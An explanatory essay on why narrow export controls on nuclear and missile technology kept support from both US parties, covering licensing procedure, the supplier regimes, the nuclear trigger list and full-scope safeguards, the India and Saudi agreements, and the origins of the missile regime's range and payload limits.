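# Why narrow export controls on nuclear and missile technology kept support from both parties

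## What export controls are and what makes their aim narrow

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can leave a country. Governments apply such rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which are products or technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles. The United States has had peacetime controls since the Export Control Act of 1949. Since the 1970s it has also worked with other exporting countries on separate rules against proliferation, the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or of missiles able to deliver them, to states or groups that lack them.

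These weapons-related rules have kept the support of both parties through many changes of government. Gerald Ford's administration helped found the group that coordinates nuclear exports in 1975, Ronald Reagan's did the same for missiles in 1987, and every president since, Democratic or Republican, has kept the country in both. Wider restrictions on trade kept losing that support. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) recounts that after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales and refused all pending and future licences for technology exports to the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted the grain embargo three months after taking office, though he took a harder line on Moscow in most other matters.

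### One shipment through the system

Suppose a company in Ohio makes turboexpanders, which chill a gas by letting it expand through a turbine, and a hydrogen supplier abroad orders one. Gas companies use these machines to liquefy hydrogen, but a plant could also use one to produce heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a state make plutonium.

The company first checks whether its product matches an entry on the control list, the published list of items that need a licence. Most entries set technical thresholds. For turboexpanders, the international version of the entry depends partly on the temperature of the gas as it leaves the machine. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), which maintains that version, recently lowered the temperature range to match how the machines operate. A product that matches no entry goes into a residual class, which is mostly low-technology consumer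 goods, and often needs no licence.

A machine on the US control list may need a licence for export to one country and not to another. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as missile technology or nuclear nonproliferation, and the exporter checks those reasons against the destination on a country chart, as the National Law Review explains. If the chart marks any of those reasons for that country, the sale needs a licence unless a standing exception covers it.

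The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, also tells exporters to find out who will receive the item, what they will do with it and what other work they do. The answers can override the earlier steps. Under a rule known as a catch-all control, the Ohio company may need a licence even for a valve that appears on no list if it knows that its customer is working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to carry them.

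Once the company applies, officials have nine days under BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on processing applications, to approve the application, return it, give notice of a refusal or send it to other departments. Those departments then have thirty days to recommend an answer, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. The State Department chairs one interagency group for nuclear items and another for missile technology. When departments disagree, the case can go through three committees and then to the president. The application must be decided or referred to the president within ninety days, not counting pauses such as the time taken to check the buyer's reliability. If BIS plans to refuse, it must give its reasons as far as national security allows, along with any changes that would make it reconsider. The company then has twenty days to reply and can appeal a final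 refusal.

A licence covers only the item, the use and the parties in the application, and one based on a false statement is void from the day of issue. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to twenty years in prison.

This sequence does not determine what the controls are for. Wallerstein and Snyder note that since 1949 the executive branch has had broad authority to decide what goes on the list, largely without public comment and with almost no court review. An administration could list turboexpanders to hinder a bomb programme or to hold back a rival's energy industry, and the exporter would fill in the same form in either case.

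### Four aims

Stopping proliferation differs in practice from holding back a single rival, even when both concern weapons. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a panel study of US controls at the end of the Cold War, compared the two. Restraining Soviet weapons development involved one main target and advanced technology that few countries could sell, while restraining chemical weapons involved many possible buyers and much simpler goods that were widely sold and mostly harmless. The panel gave the example of a plant at Rabta in Libya, where outsiders struggled to prove whether the plant made weapons or pharmaceuticals.

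A strategic embargo is a ban limited to items that contribute directly and significantly to an adversary's military strength. Economic warfare tries to weaken the adversary's whole economy, and thereby its military power. In *Strategies of Economic Containment*, the political scientist Mastanduno (1985) illustrated the difference with Soviet computer chips. American intelligence judged in 1982 that the Soviet Union could make enough basic chips for its armed forces, but not enough for its economy. A strategic embargo would therefore let a Western firm sell it those chips, while economic warfare would forbid the sale because the chips would help modernise Soviet industry. But a strategic embargo would still block the transfer of know-how for making the chips if Soviet engineers could use it to produce more sophisticated ones for weapons.

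Other scholars distinguish the two policies less sharply. Thomas Schelling, whose 1958 definition The Foreign Service Journal (2025) revisits, treated export controls in general as economic warfare, worthwhile when they reduce the other side's military strength by enough to justify their cost. The historian Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, regarded economic warfare as a continuum and the strategic embargo as a tool that could serve it. Førland's analysis explains why the wider aim is hard to contain. On one theory, a good is strategic if the adversary needs it and makes it inefficiently, since importing it frees workers and capital for other uses. Nearly all goods have some bearing on a war effort, and in both world wars attempts to block strategic trade ended in embargoes on almost everything. Mastanduno's sharper distinction is the better guide to the politics,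 because governments quarrelled over exactly the trade that lay between the two policies. Congress adopted the wider aim in 1962, when it allowed controls on goods that could add to an adversary's "military or economic potential".

Unlike the other aims, pressure over a government's conduct is conditional. The economic historian Harrison, in *Key issues in economic warfare*, separates coercive sanctions, which offer a bargain (if you do this, we will do that), from constraining ones, which reduce the adversary's resources whatever it does. He points out that the categories overlap, since even a threat of economic warfare is an attempt to change behaviour. Carter's grain restrictions were mainly coercive, as was the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, in which Congress tied normal trade terms for the Soviet Union to freer emigration. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)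 makes a related distinction between export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients for the sake of common security, and trade sanctions, which single out a state or buyer to change its behaviour.

### Narrow in items, in targets or in purpose

An export control can be narrow because it covers few items, applies to few countries or serves a limited purpose. It can also be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. The nuclear suppliers restrict a limited list of goods but apply one standard to every destination. A total embargo covers nearly everything but applies to only one country, as the US embargoes on Vietnam and Libya did when the National Academies panel wrote its report.

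A control list can also grow while its purpose stays military. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western controls on the Soviet Union and China, describes how this happened after a Pentagon task force recommended in 1976 that controls cover design and manufacturing know-how instead of finished products. Both civilian and military factories use such know-how. The task force even wanted to control computers in ordinary commercial use, arguing that they raised Soviet "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Even a short list can serve a broad purpose. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of chip-design software and a particular Nvidia chip to China. By August it had permitted both, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

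The regulations list the items and the targets, but the purpose is harder to establish because an observer has to infer it from which sales officials refuse and what they would accept in return for allowing them. Governments deciding whether to join in care most about whether that purpose is narrow.

### The supplier regimes

One country's refusal to sell achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere. Exporting states therefore coordinate through four supplier regimes, which are informal groups that agree on common control lists and guidelines. Each member applies these through its own law. The membership figures below come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (2026), the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) and, for missiles, *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the nonprofit Nuclear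 Threat Initiative (NTI).

| Regime | Subject | Founded | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material, equipment and technology, and related dual-use items | 1975 | 48 governments |
| Australia Group | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 1985 | 42 countries and the European Union |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and drones able to deliver such weapons, and related dual-use items | 1987 | 35 countries |
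| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 1996 | 42 countries |

All four regimes work by consensus, and none can grant or refuse a licence. Wassenaar differs from the others in dealing with conventional arms. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, but it has no named adversary. Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group and has lately used the consensus rule to veto new entries on the control lists. Even so, SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025, found that the regimes were still making small updates and that there was no significant effort to dismantle them.

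### Judging durability and explaining it

A control has cross-party durability if it survives changes of the governing party. The evidence for this is in votes, renewals and repeals, and in how each administration applies the control. Votes alone can mislead, because a law can pass and then go unenforced. A control that ends early has not necessarily failed, since a president may lift a sanction in return for the concession it was meant to win. That was not the case with the grain embargo, which Reagan ended while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Durability also does not show that a control works. The Foreign Service Journal cites a 1986 CIA report which found that, after almost four decades of export controls, the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind the American one, and that the controls were only "possibly" a factor.

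The main hypothesis is that a limited aim produces lasting agreement. Politicians who disagree about how to treat Moscow or Beijing can still agree that no more countries should get nuclear weapons. An ally can refuse to sell weapons components without supporting the rest of Washington's foreign policy. *Hard Then, Harder Now* lends this some support, finding that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow strategic embargo. Research on sanctions is also suggestive. Kline and Hwang (2021), in *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, summarise a study of 174 cases by Hufbauer and colleagues, in which about a third succeeded at least partly and those with narrower aims did better. But that study measured whether the target gave way, not whether the country imposing the sanctions stayed united.

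Several other explanations would fit the record of support from both parties about as well. One is that little commerce was at stake. A grain embargo hurts farmers across whole states, while a refusal to sell missile parts may hurt only a handful of firms. If this explains the support, even a control with a purely military purpose should lose support once it affects a large industry.

Another possible explanation for the support is that the targets were weak. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had countries such as North Korea and Iran in mind, which are small markets for exporters and have few ways to retaliate economically. China is a huge market and can retaliate, as it has done by restricting exports of critical minerals.

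The superpowers also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons scarce. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1991 the National Academies panel called Soviet participation critical to any effort to control the spread of weapons. If agreement rested on this common interest, it should weaken as rivalry returns. Russia's vetoes partly fit that prediction, since they have blocked additions to the lists but have not undone existing controls.

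The remaining explanation is that voting for the controls committed senators to little. A waiver is a power in a statute that lets the president set aside a penalty or condition, usually with a report to Congress. Where one exists, a senator can vote for a harsh penalty knowing that the White House need not impose it. If so, the parties agreed more on the text of the law than on policy, and what presidents did when an important partner broke the rules would be better evidence of support than the votes.

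Narrow export controls may have kept support from both parties because their aim was narrow, or because they cost businesses little and targeted weak countries. These explanations are hard to separate because a control limited to weapons tends to affect less trade and provoke fewer powerful countries. Separating them requires cases in which a narrow control affected a large industry or a strong rival.

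## How the nuclear rules separate weapons work from civil trade

Nuclear power is a large export industry, so even narrow controls on it could cost companies real money. But civil nuclear technology can also help a country build weapons. Every power reactor produces plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel, by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, can enrich it further for a bomb. Because few of the goods are useful only for weapons, governments allowed the trade on condition that inspectors could check what the buyer did with the goods.

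### The treaty's condition and the trigger list

The condition comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise not to acquire the weapons. Article III.2, whose text appears in the Zangger Committee's *Our mission*, governs exports to countries other than those five. It applies to nuclear material and to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making, processing or using plutonium or enriched uranium. A member may not supply either for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material is under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. When a member sells a reactor to one of these countries, inspectors therefore check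 the fuel that goes in and the plutonium that comes out.

Treaty members without nuclear weapons must already accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The article matters most for buyers outside the treaty, which may have accepted no other nonproliferation obligation, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). But these buyers had to admit inspectors only to the imported reactor and could run another one without inspections.

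Fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to settle what equipment the article covered. The group was named after its chairman, the Swiss official Claude Zangger, and its members agreed that its decisions would not be legally binding. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), they reached "understandings" in 1972 in two memoranda, one on nuclear material and the other on equipment. The equipment memorandum contained the trigger list, which names items whose export triggers safeguards. A committee paper published by the United Nations (2005) sets out the conditions for a buyer outside the treaty. The buyer must not use the goods for nuclear explosives, must accept safeguards on them, and must not re-export them to another state outside the treaty that refuses safeguards. The members also wanted fair competition, so that no supplier could win an order by demanding less than its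 rivals.

### India's test and the London guidelines

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. It had never joined the NPT, and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. The test showed suppliers that a general promise of peaceful use gave them little assurance. France's absence from both the treaty and the Zangger Committee also became a more serious problem, because France exported nuclear technology.

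In 1975 seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1978 the group had fifteen members and had published guidelines that adopted a trigger list and went beyond the treaty. Buyers had to renounce all nuclear explosives, including supposedly peaceful ones, and guard the material against theft. Suppliers also promised restraint in selling plants for enrichment or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

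The United States also sought full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities and not only the imported items, but the members did not agree to them. They did not agree on controls for dual-use goods either, and after 1978 they stopped meeting for more than a decade.

### Iraq and the rules of 1992

Iraq took advantage of the lack of dual-use controls. It had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, but in the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme in buildings it did not declare to inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group explains in *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* that much of this effort went into buying dual-use items that the guidelines left out and using them to build trigger-list items. Iraq could buy special steel and the machines for shaping it into tubes instead of ordering a centrifuge, and European companies sold it such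 machines.

The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991, days after the Gulf War and before inspectors had uncovered most of the Iraqi programme. They acknowledged that they had no common controls on dual-use exports and set up a working group to draft a control list, according to a British diplomatic record, *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023). In July 1992 the British government told Parliament that 27 countries had agreed on the list and on guidelines for applying it (Hansard, 1992). The first version had about 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide by VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification.

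In the same year the group finally made full-scope safeguards a condition for supplying trigger-list items to non-nuclear-weapon states. This was a response to countries such as India, Pakistan and Israel, which admitted inspectors to some plants but not others. It would not have stopped Iraq, which already had full-scope safeguards.

The Additional Protocol, introduced in 1997 to help detect hidden sites, is a voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA inspect at short notice and visit places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. By 2026, 144 states had ratified such an agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

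### What American law requires

The United States had written full-scope safeguards into law fourteen years before the Suppliers Group adopted them. The US Congress, in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, set six criteria for exports of nuclear material, reactors and sensitive technology:

- Safeguards must cover the export and any plutonium or enriched uranium made with it.
- The buyer may not use it for a nuclear explosive or for research on one.
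- The buyer must protect it against theft and sabotage.
- The buyer needs American consent to pass it to another country.
- The buyer needs American consent to reprocess the fuel.
- If the export is sensitive technology, such as unpublished know-how for an enrichment plant, the same conditions extend to whatever the buyer builds with it.

A separate section added full-scope safeguards, for licence applications filed more than eighteen months after the Act.

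The Carter administration had wanted a gentler approach. In the White House's *Fact Sheet on the Proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy Act of 1977* (1977), it proposed requiring full-scope safeguards in new cooperation agreements and renegotiating the old ones. It argued that this would work better than unilaterally imposing new licensing conditions, and warned that rival bills in Congress could halt nuclear exports at once and damage relations with allies. The final Act gave buyers some time but then required full-scope safeguards for export licences as well. It passed with almost no opposition. The requirement is still in force in the US Code, under *Additional export criterion and procedures*, and apart from a renumbering, its only amendment since 1978 updated the name of a House committee.

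The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, licenses exports of reactors and fuel after the executive branch has judged that the sale would not harm national security. It also licenses parts made for reactors, for which the Act set only three specific criteria: safeguards, no explosive use, and no transfer onward without consent. The Commerce Department handles dual-use goods. Nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state must stop if that state tests a nuclear device, ends safeguards or seriously violates a safeguards agreement. The president can waive this cutoff and the full-scope safeguards condition, subject to review by Congress.

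Before American companies can export reactors or fuel, the United States and the partner country need a 123 agreement, named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The 1978 Act set nine requirements for these agreements. Several, including full-scope safeguards, repeat the export criteria. Others add that safeguards must last as long as the material stays in the country, even if the agreement ends, and that the partner may not put the goods to any military use. The United States can demand the goods back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends safeguards. The partner also needs American consent to enrich the material and American approval of where it stores plutonium.

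A civil nuclear cooperation agreement that meets all nine nonproliferation criteria in US law takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president exempts an agreement from any of the criteria, Congress must vote to approve it. Each export under the agreement still needs its own licence.

### Three exports to two buyers

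Suppose buyers in two countries each order a coolant pump made for a power reactor, a rotor tube made for an enrichment centrifuge, and a high-precision machine tool for a car factory from an American company. One country is an NPT member with full-scope safeguards, while the other is outside the treaty and keeps some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors.

| Product | Buyer with full-scope safeguards | Buyer with uninspected plants |
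|---|---|---|
| Reactor coolant pump | Licence likely, with pledges on use and onward transfer | Refusal, with a narrow exception for reactor safety |
| Centrifuge rotor tube | Refusal likely, even with inspections | Refusal |
| Machine tool | Licence likely if the car factory is genuine | Licence possible if the car factory is genuine |

Under Article III.2 alone, the company could have sold the pump to the second country as long as inspectors had access to that one reactor. Since 1992, the guidelines have required the buyer to open all its civil nuclear plants to inspectors before the sale.

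The rotor tube is different because safeguards protect less well against misuse of an enrichment plant. A country can hide centrifuges in small buildings or underground, and the plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. The guidelines therefore discourage such sales to anyone. Since 2011 they have also called for the buyer to have an Additional Protocol or, until it does, other suitable arrangements with the IAEA. That alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other.

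Whether the machine tool can be exported depends more on its use than on the country buying it. Suppliers should refuse to sell it for use in nuclear explosives or an uninspected nuclear plant, or where they see an unacceptable risk of diversion. A car maker in either country can buy one. But the IAEA inspects only nuclear material, so nobody routinely checks the tool after delivery. Officials depend largely on what the buyer tells them, what intelligence agencies know and occasional visits to the factory. The rules are least effective at separating weapons work from civil trade for goods like these, which are the kind Iraq bought.

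### Why exporters could accept the rules

A company that sells reactor pumps loses only the few customers that refuse inspection, and its foreign competitors are supposed to turn the same customers away. In return, the 1978 Act requires the Commission to grant exporters a licence once they have met the legal conditions. It also commits the United States to a reliable supply of nuclear fuel for countries that follow nonproliferation policies, and it ordered the government to expand uranium enrichment at home to meet that commitment. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law*, Carter (1978) told exporters to expect more predictable licensing and promised a stable framework for nuclear commerce.

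Arms controllers gained inspections in more places and a policy against selling the most dangerous plants. They didn't have to agree with the industry about the merits of nuclear power, so a senator who wanted more reactor orders could vote for the same bill as one who wanted more inspectors.

Foreign governments were less content with the rules. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, a history of the law, describes worldwide controversy over the Act's unilateral character and over Congress's view that commercial reprocessing was inherently dangerous. European countries and Japan planned to reuse plutonium as reactor fuel and regarded this as ordinary civil industry. Suppliers agreed least where the American rules restricted activities that allies considered legitimate, even though those rules were still meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

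### The exemption for India

The full-scope condition shut India out of most nuclear trade. In July 2005 George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to reopen that trade. Under the plan that followed, India would place 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and tighten its own export controls. It would keep its weapons and leave the other eight reactors uninspected.

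Supporters argued that refusing nuclear trade with India for three decades had not disarmed it, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not been the source of a smuggling network. More of India's reactors would now be open to inspectors. The administration also wanted a closer partnership with a large democracy on China's border, and it predicted sales for American reactor companies.

Opponents replied that India would get the main benefit of NPT membership without giving up its weapons, and that other countries would ask for the same. They also objected that imported fuel would leave more of India's scarce uranium for bombs. This objection was strong because safeguards inspectors can confirm that imported uranium stays in a civil reactor, but have no authority over the domestic uranium it replaces.

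The arrangement did not meet the full-scope requirement, so Congress had to pass an enabling law, the Hyde Act. In 2006 the House passed its version by 359 votes to 68, and the Senate passed its own by 85 to 12. The law let the president waive the requirement for India and ended the waiver if India conducted another nuclear test.

The Suppliers Group, which works by consensus, then had to make its own exception. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland complained in August 2008 that the draft had too few conditions. They gave way on 6 September, after three days of intense American diplomacy and a pledge by India to keep the moratorium and not to share sensitive technology. Congress approved the final agreement within weeks, by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. Most opponents were Democrats, but Barack Obama and Joe Biden, then their party's candidates for president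 and vice-president, voted in favour.

These majorities cast doubt on the idea that a narrow aim is enough to keep a rule in force. Large numbers in both parties voted to set the rule aside for a big, friendly country with a promising market. The parties may have agreed on the rule for so long partly because they had given up little by excluding India. But the exception took three years, two acts of Congress and the consent of every member of the Suppliers Group, and no other country has received one. The general condition stayed in American law and in the guidelines.

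The Nuclear Suppliers Group lost some of its authority after it exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, which also lacks those safeguards, and said that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. China did not rely on the Indian precedent, so it's hard to know how much the exemption contributed. China has also opposed India's bid to join the group, pointing out that Pakistan remains outside, and by 2024 several other large suppliers were privately reluctant to admit either country. The Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since the U.S.-Indian nuclear agreement, despite the sales that were promised.

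### Saudi Arabia and the terms beyond the legal minimum

Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT and has full-scope safeguards, so its 123 agreement with the United States, signed in July 2026, needed no exemption from the nine requirements. The dispute is about the Additional Protocol and a promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, two further terms that American negotiators had long sought. The United Arab Emirates made that promise in 2009, and it became known as the gold standard.

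Both terms used to have support from both parties. Democratic and Republican administrations had negotiated with the Saudis since 2009, and the talks repeatedly stalled over these terms, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. As a Republican senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required both. It did not pass, but a defence law for 2020 required the Additional Protocol for new agreements unless the president justified its absence in a report to Congress. In November 2025 Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, both said that a Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. The Trump administration sent Congress a report justifying the protocol's absence that month. The agreement contains neither term, and Rubio,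 now secretary of state, co-signed the accompanying memorandum.

The IAEA will carry out extra inspections in place of the Protocol at the sites where the two countries cooperate. It will give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if inspectors are already there. The Arms Control Association objects that this arrangement doesn't cover work that Saudi Arabia does alone and apparently gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites.

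The two governments will also spend two years studying enrichment in the kingdom. If they then agree to go ahead, a plant there with American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, which is enough for most reactors. After a further study the limit could rise to 20 percent, and reaching that level takes most of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. The Saudi crown prince has said his country would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb.

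The Trump administration supports the nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia mainly because it expects orders for American companies and wants to keep China and Russia from winning them. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). Risch argued that Riyadh would otherwise turn to China. That is plausible for reactors but less so for enrichment, since China and Russia already cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear energy and neither has supplied it with enrichment technology.

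On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 to block a resolution against the Saudi nuclear deal (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Three Republicans joined every Democrat present in supporting the resolution. Risch, who had called for the gold standard a year earlier, spoke for the deal. This fits the suspicion that some of the consensus between the parties was on the text of the law more than on policy. Republicans could support strict terms until a president of their own party negotiated a deal that lacked those terms. However, the vote left the 1978 requirements unchanged, and neither side had proposed abandoning them.

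The agreement was due to take effect on 14 December, but both governments must first exchange diplomatic notes. Trump has also said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Democrats who oppose the agreement plan to revisit it when their party controls Congress.

Other countries are watching the terms the United States offers in its civil nuclear cooperation deals, known as 123 agreements. Trump signed an order in May 2025 to pursue at least 20 new ones by January 2029, and a State Department official told Congress in March 2026 that Trump had negotiated five, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Democratic lawmakers express concerns over Saudi Arabia 123 agreement* (2026). The United States has also dropped its opposition to enrichment in South Korea, though it does not plan to supply the technology. The United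 Arab Emirates can ask to renegotiate its promise not to enrich uranium if a neighbour gets better terms.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot stop the US nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, because its guidelines do not legally bind members. The group's 2011 rule on enrichment technology allows an alternative to an Additional Protocol, and Washington might argue that the special Saudi inspections qualify. The United States pushed for that rule, but its public assessment of the Saudi agreement does not address the apparent conflict between the two. The Arms Control Association warns that other suppliers could now offer their own partners similar exceptions.

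## How the missile rules draw a line by range and payload

No agency inspects missiles the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material, and a country that has bought a rocket can change what it carries. The missile suppliers therefore relied mainly on refusing to sell. They set two thresholds for deciding which rockets to refuse, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres.

### From Reagan's directive to a seven-country policy

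American officials began to worry about other countries' rockets in the 1970s. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists some of the events that alarmed them: South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched a space rocket in 1980. On 30 November 1982, Reagan signed a secret directive, NSDD-70, which made it American policy to hinder the spread of foreign military missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons.

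The directive, since declassified as the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), covered any unmanned rocket or aircraft that a country could reasonably modify to carry a nuclear warhead "beyond an immediate tactical area", but gave no figures for range or payload. Officials had to refuse exports that would help a foreign strategic missile programme. With the president's approval, they could exempt friends and allies case by case if the buyer promised not to pass the goods on. They could also approve dual-use equipment for a clearly peaceful project if it would give a missile programme no more than marginal benefit. Reagan also told them to seek the cooperation of other supplier countries.

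Richard Speier, who joined the Pentagon in 1982 to start its nonproliferation office, helped negotiate that cooperation. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) is his account of it. Vann Van Diepen, who later led American work on the regime for many years, warns in a foreword that the account reflects Speier's perspective, including a dislike of the State Department.

The G7 countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany) negotiated for more than four years before announcing the Missile Technology Control Regime on 16 April 1987. France, Italy and West Germany did not publicise their participation. Ozga notes that the new restrictions were almost identical to existing American ones, so the other six countries had in effect adopted American policy.

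The seven founders considered a treaty but decided against it, and Speier's *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* gives several reasons. Countries that sign a treaty usually want to be assured that it permits whatever it does not forbid. That can work for a ban on a whole class of weapons, but the seven had no objection to many antitank and air-defence missiles, and some components could be used in both these and the missiles they feared. A treaty that left such cases to judgement would have needed an organisation to settle disputes, and the founders had seen how much staff time CoCom consumed. A global treaty would also have had to offer something in return for giving up missiles, as the NPT does with peaceful nuclear technology. Speier expected the countries that gave up missiles to ask for space rockets.

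### Where the two numbers came from

A Pentagon working group turned Reagan's general definition into figures on 3 June 1983. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, includes Speier's description of the meeting. For the payload, the group relied on a staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a country of concern was likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group chose 500 kilograms, close to the bottom of the estimate.

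The range limit was based on Korea, the most compact region where such missiles were expected to spread. A military planner there would want to keep launchers well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets far beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres.

The group also proposed an accuracy test, which would have covered missiles accurate enough for half of them to land within 10 kilometres of the target, because a larger error would significantly reduce the damage from a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city. The regime defines a controlled missile only by payload and range.

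A Canadian government statement that Ozga cites explained the 300-kilometre range a little differently, as the distance that mattered in most regions where a country might use nuclear missiles. The statement also called it a convenient limit that suppliers could realistically agree on.

### What a lighter warhead does to range

Iraq showed how much a buyer can change a missile after the sale. The Soviet Union had supplied it with the Scud-B, which could carry a warhead of about 1,000 kilograms about 300 kilometres, too short a range to reach Tehran from Iraq. Iraqi engineers fitted a lighter warhead, about 500 kilograms by most published figures, and lengthened the fuel tanks. The resulting missile, the Al-Hussein, flew 600 to 650 kilometres. Iraq fired it at Tehran in 1988 and at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

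A rough calculation shows how much a lighter warhead extends a missile's range. A rocket's final speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of its mass at launch divided by its mass after the fuel has burned. A Scud-B weighs roughly 5,900 kilograms at launch and 2,100 after burning its fuel, a ratio of 2.8. Removing 500 kilograms from the warhead reduces the masses to 5,400 and 1,600 and raises the ratio to 3.4. The logarithm rises from 1.03 to 1.22, so the missile ends up about 18 percent faster. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it increases by nearly 40 percent. On this estimate, which ignores gravity and air resistance during the climb, the lighter warhead alone would extend the Scud's range to a little over 400 kilometres. Most of the remaining gain came from the extra fuel.

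Without a rule for the trade-off between range and payload, a supplier could easily evade the limits. It might sell a missile with a 900-kilogram warhead and an advertised range of 270 kilometres, and the buyer could then fit a lighter warhead and reach well past 300 kilometres. Officials therefore have to judge a missile's inherent capability. If it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, it is over the limit, whatever warhead the seller has fitted.

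The same reasoning applies to missiles built for defence. Speier's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* notes that several countries, including Iraq and Iran, based offensive missiles on the Soviet SA-2, an air-defence missile. Some large interceptors, such as Israel's Arrow, exceeded the limits, but most systems then in use, including the American Patriot, did not.

### Two categories, and why space rockets are in the first

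The regime's control list has two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to these items, which means they refuse a licence except on "rare occasions", whatever the buyer's stated purpose. In those cases, the buyer's government must give binding assurances, and the exporting government must take responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. Members never license the export of plants for making Category I items, because a country that can make missiles can also supply them to others.

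Category II covers goods with many other uses, such as propellants, navigation equipment and test equipment, as well as drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload. Members decide case by case whether to approve exports of these items. They consider the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the item would contribute to a delivery system, and whether the stated use is believable. They may well approve the sale of one navigation unit to a drone maker, but should refuse it to a firm linked to a missile programme.

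Members could still honour existing defence treaties. The United States went on supplying Britain with Trident missiles, which far exceed both limits.

The regime's founders spent a year and a half debating how to treat space rockets, according to Speier. Blocking a peaceful technology might reduce support for the regime, but a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also carry a warhead, and the same factories can build both. All seven governments eventually agreed to treat space rockets exactly like ballistic missiles. This was stricter than NSDD-70, which had left room for exports to a clearly peaceful programme.

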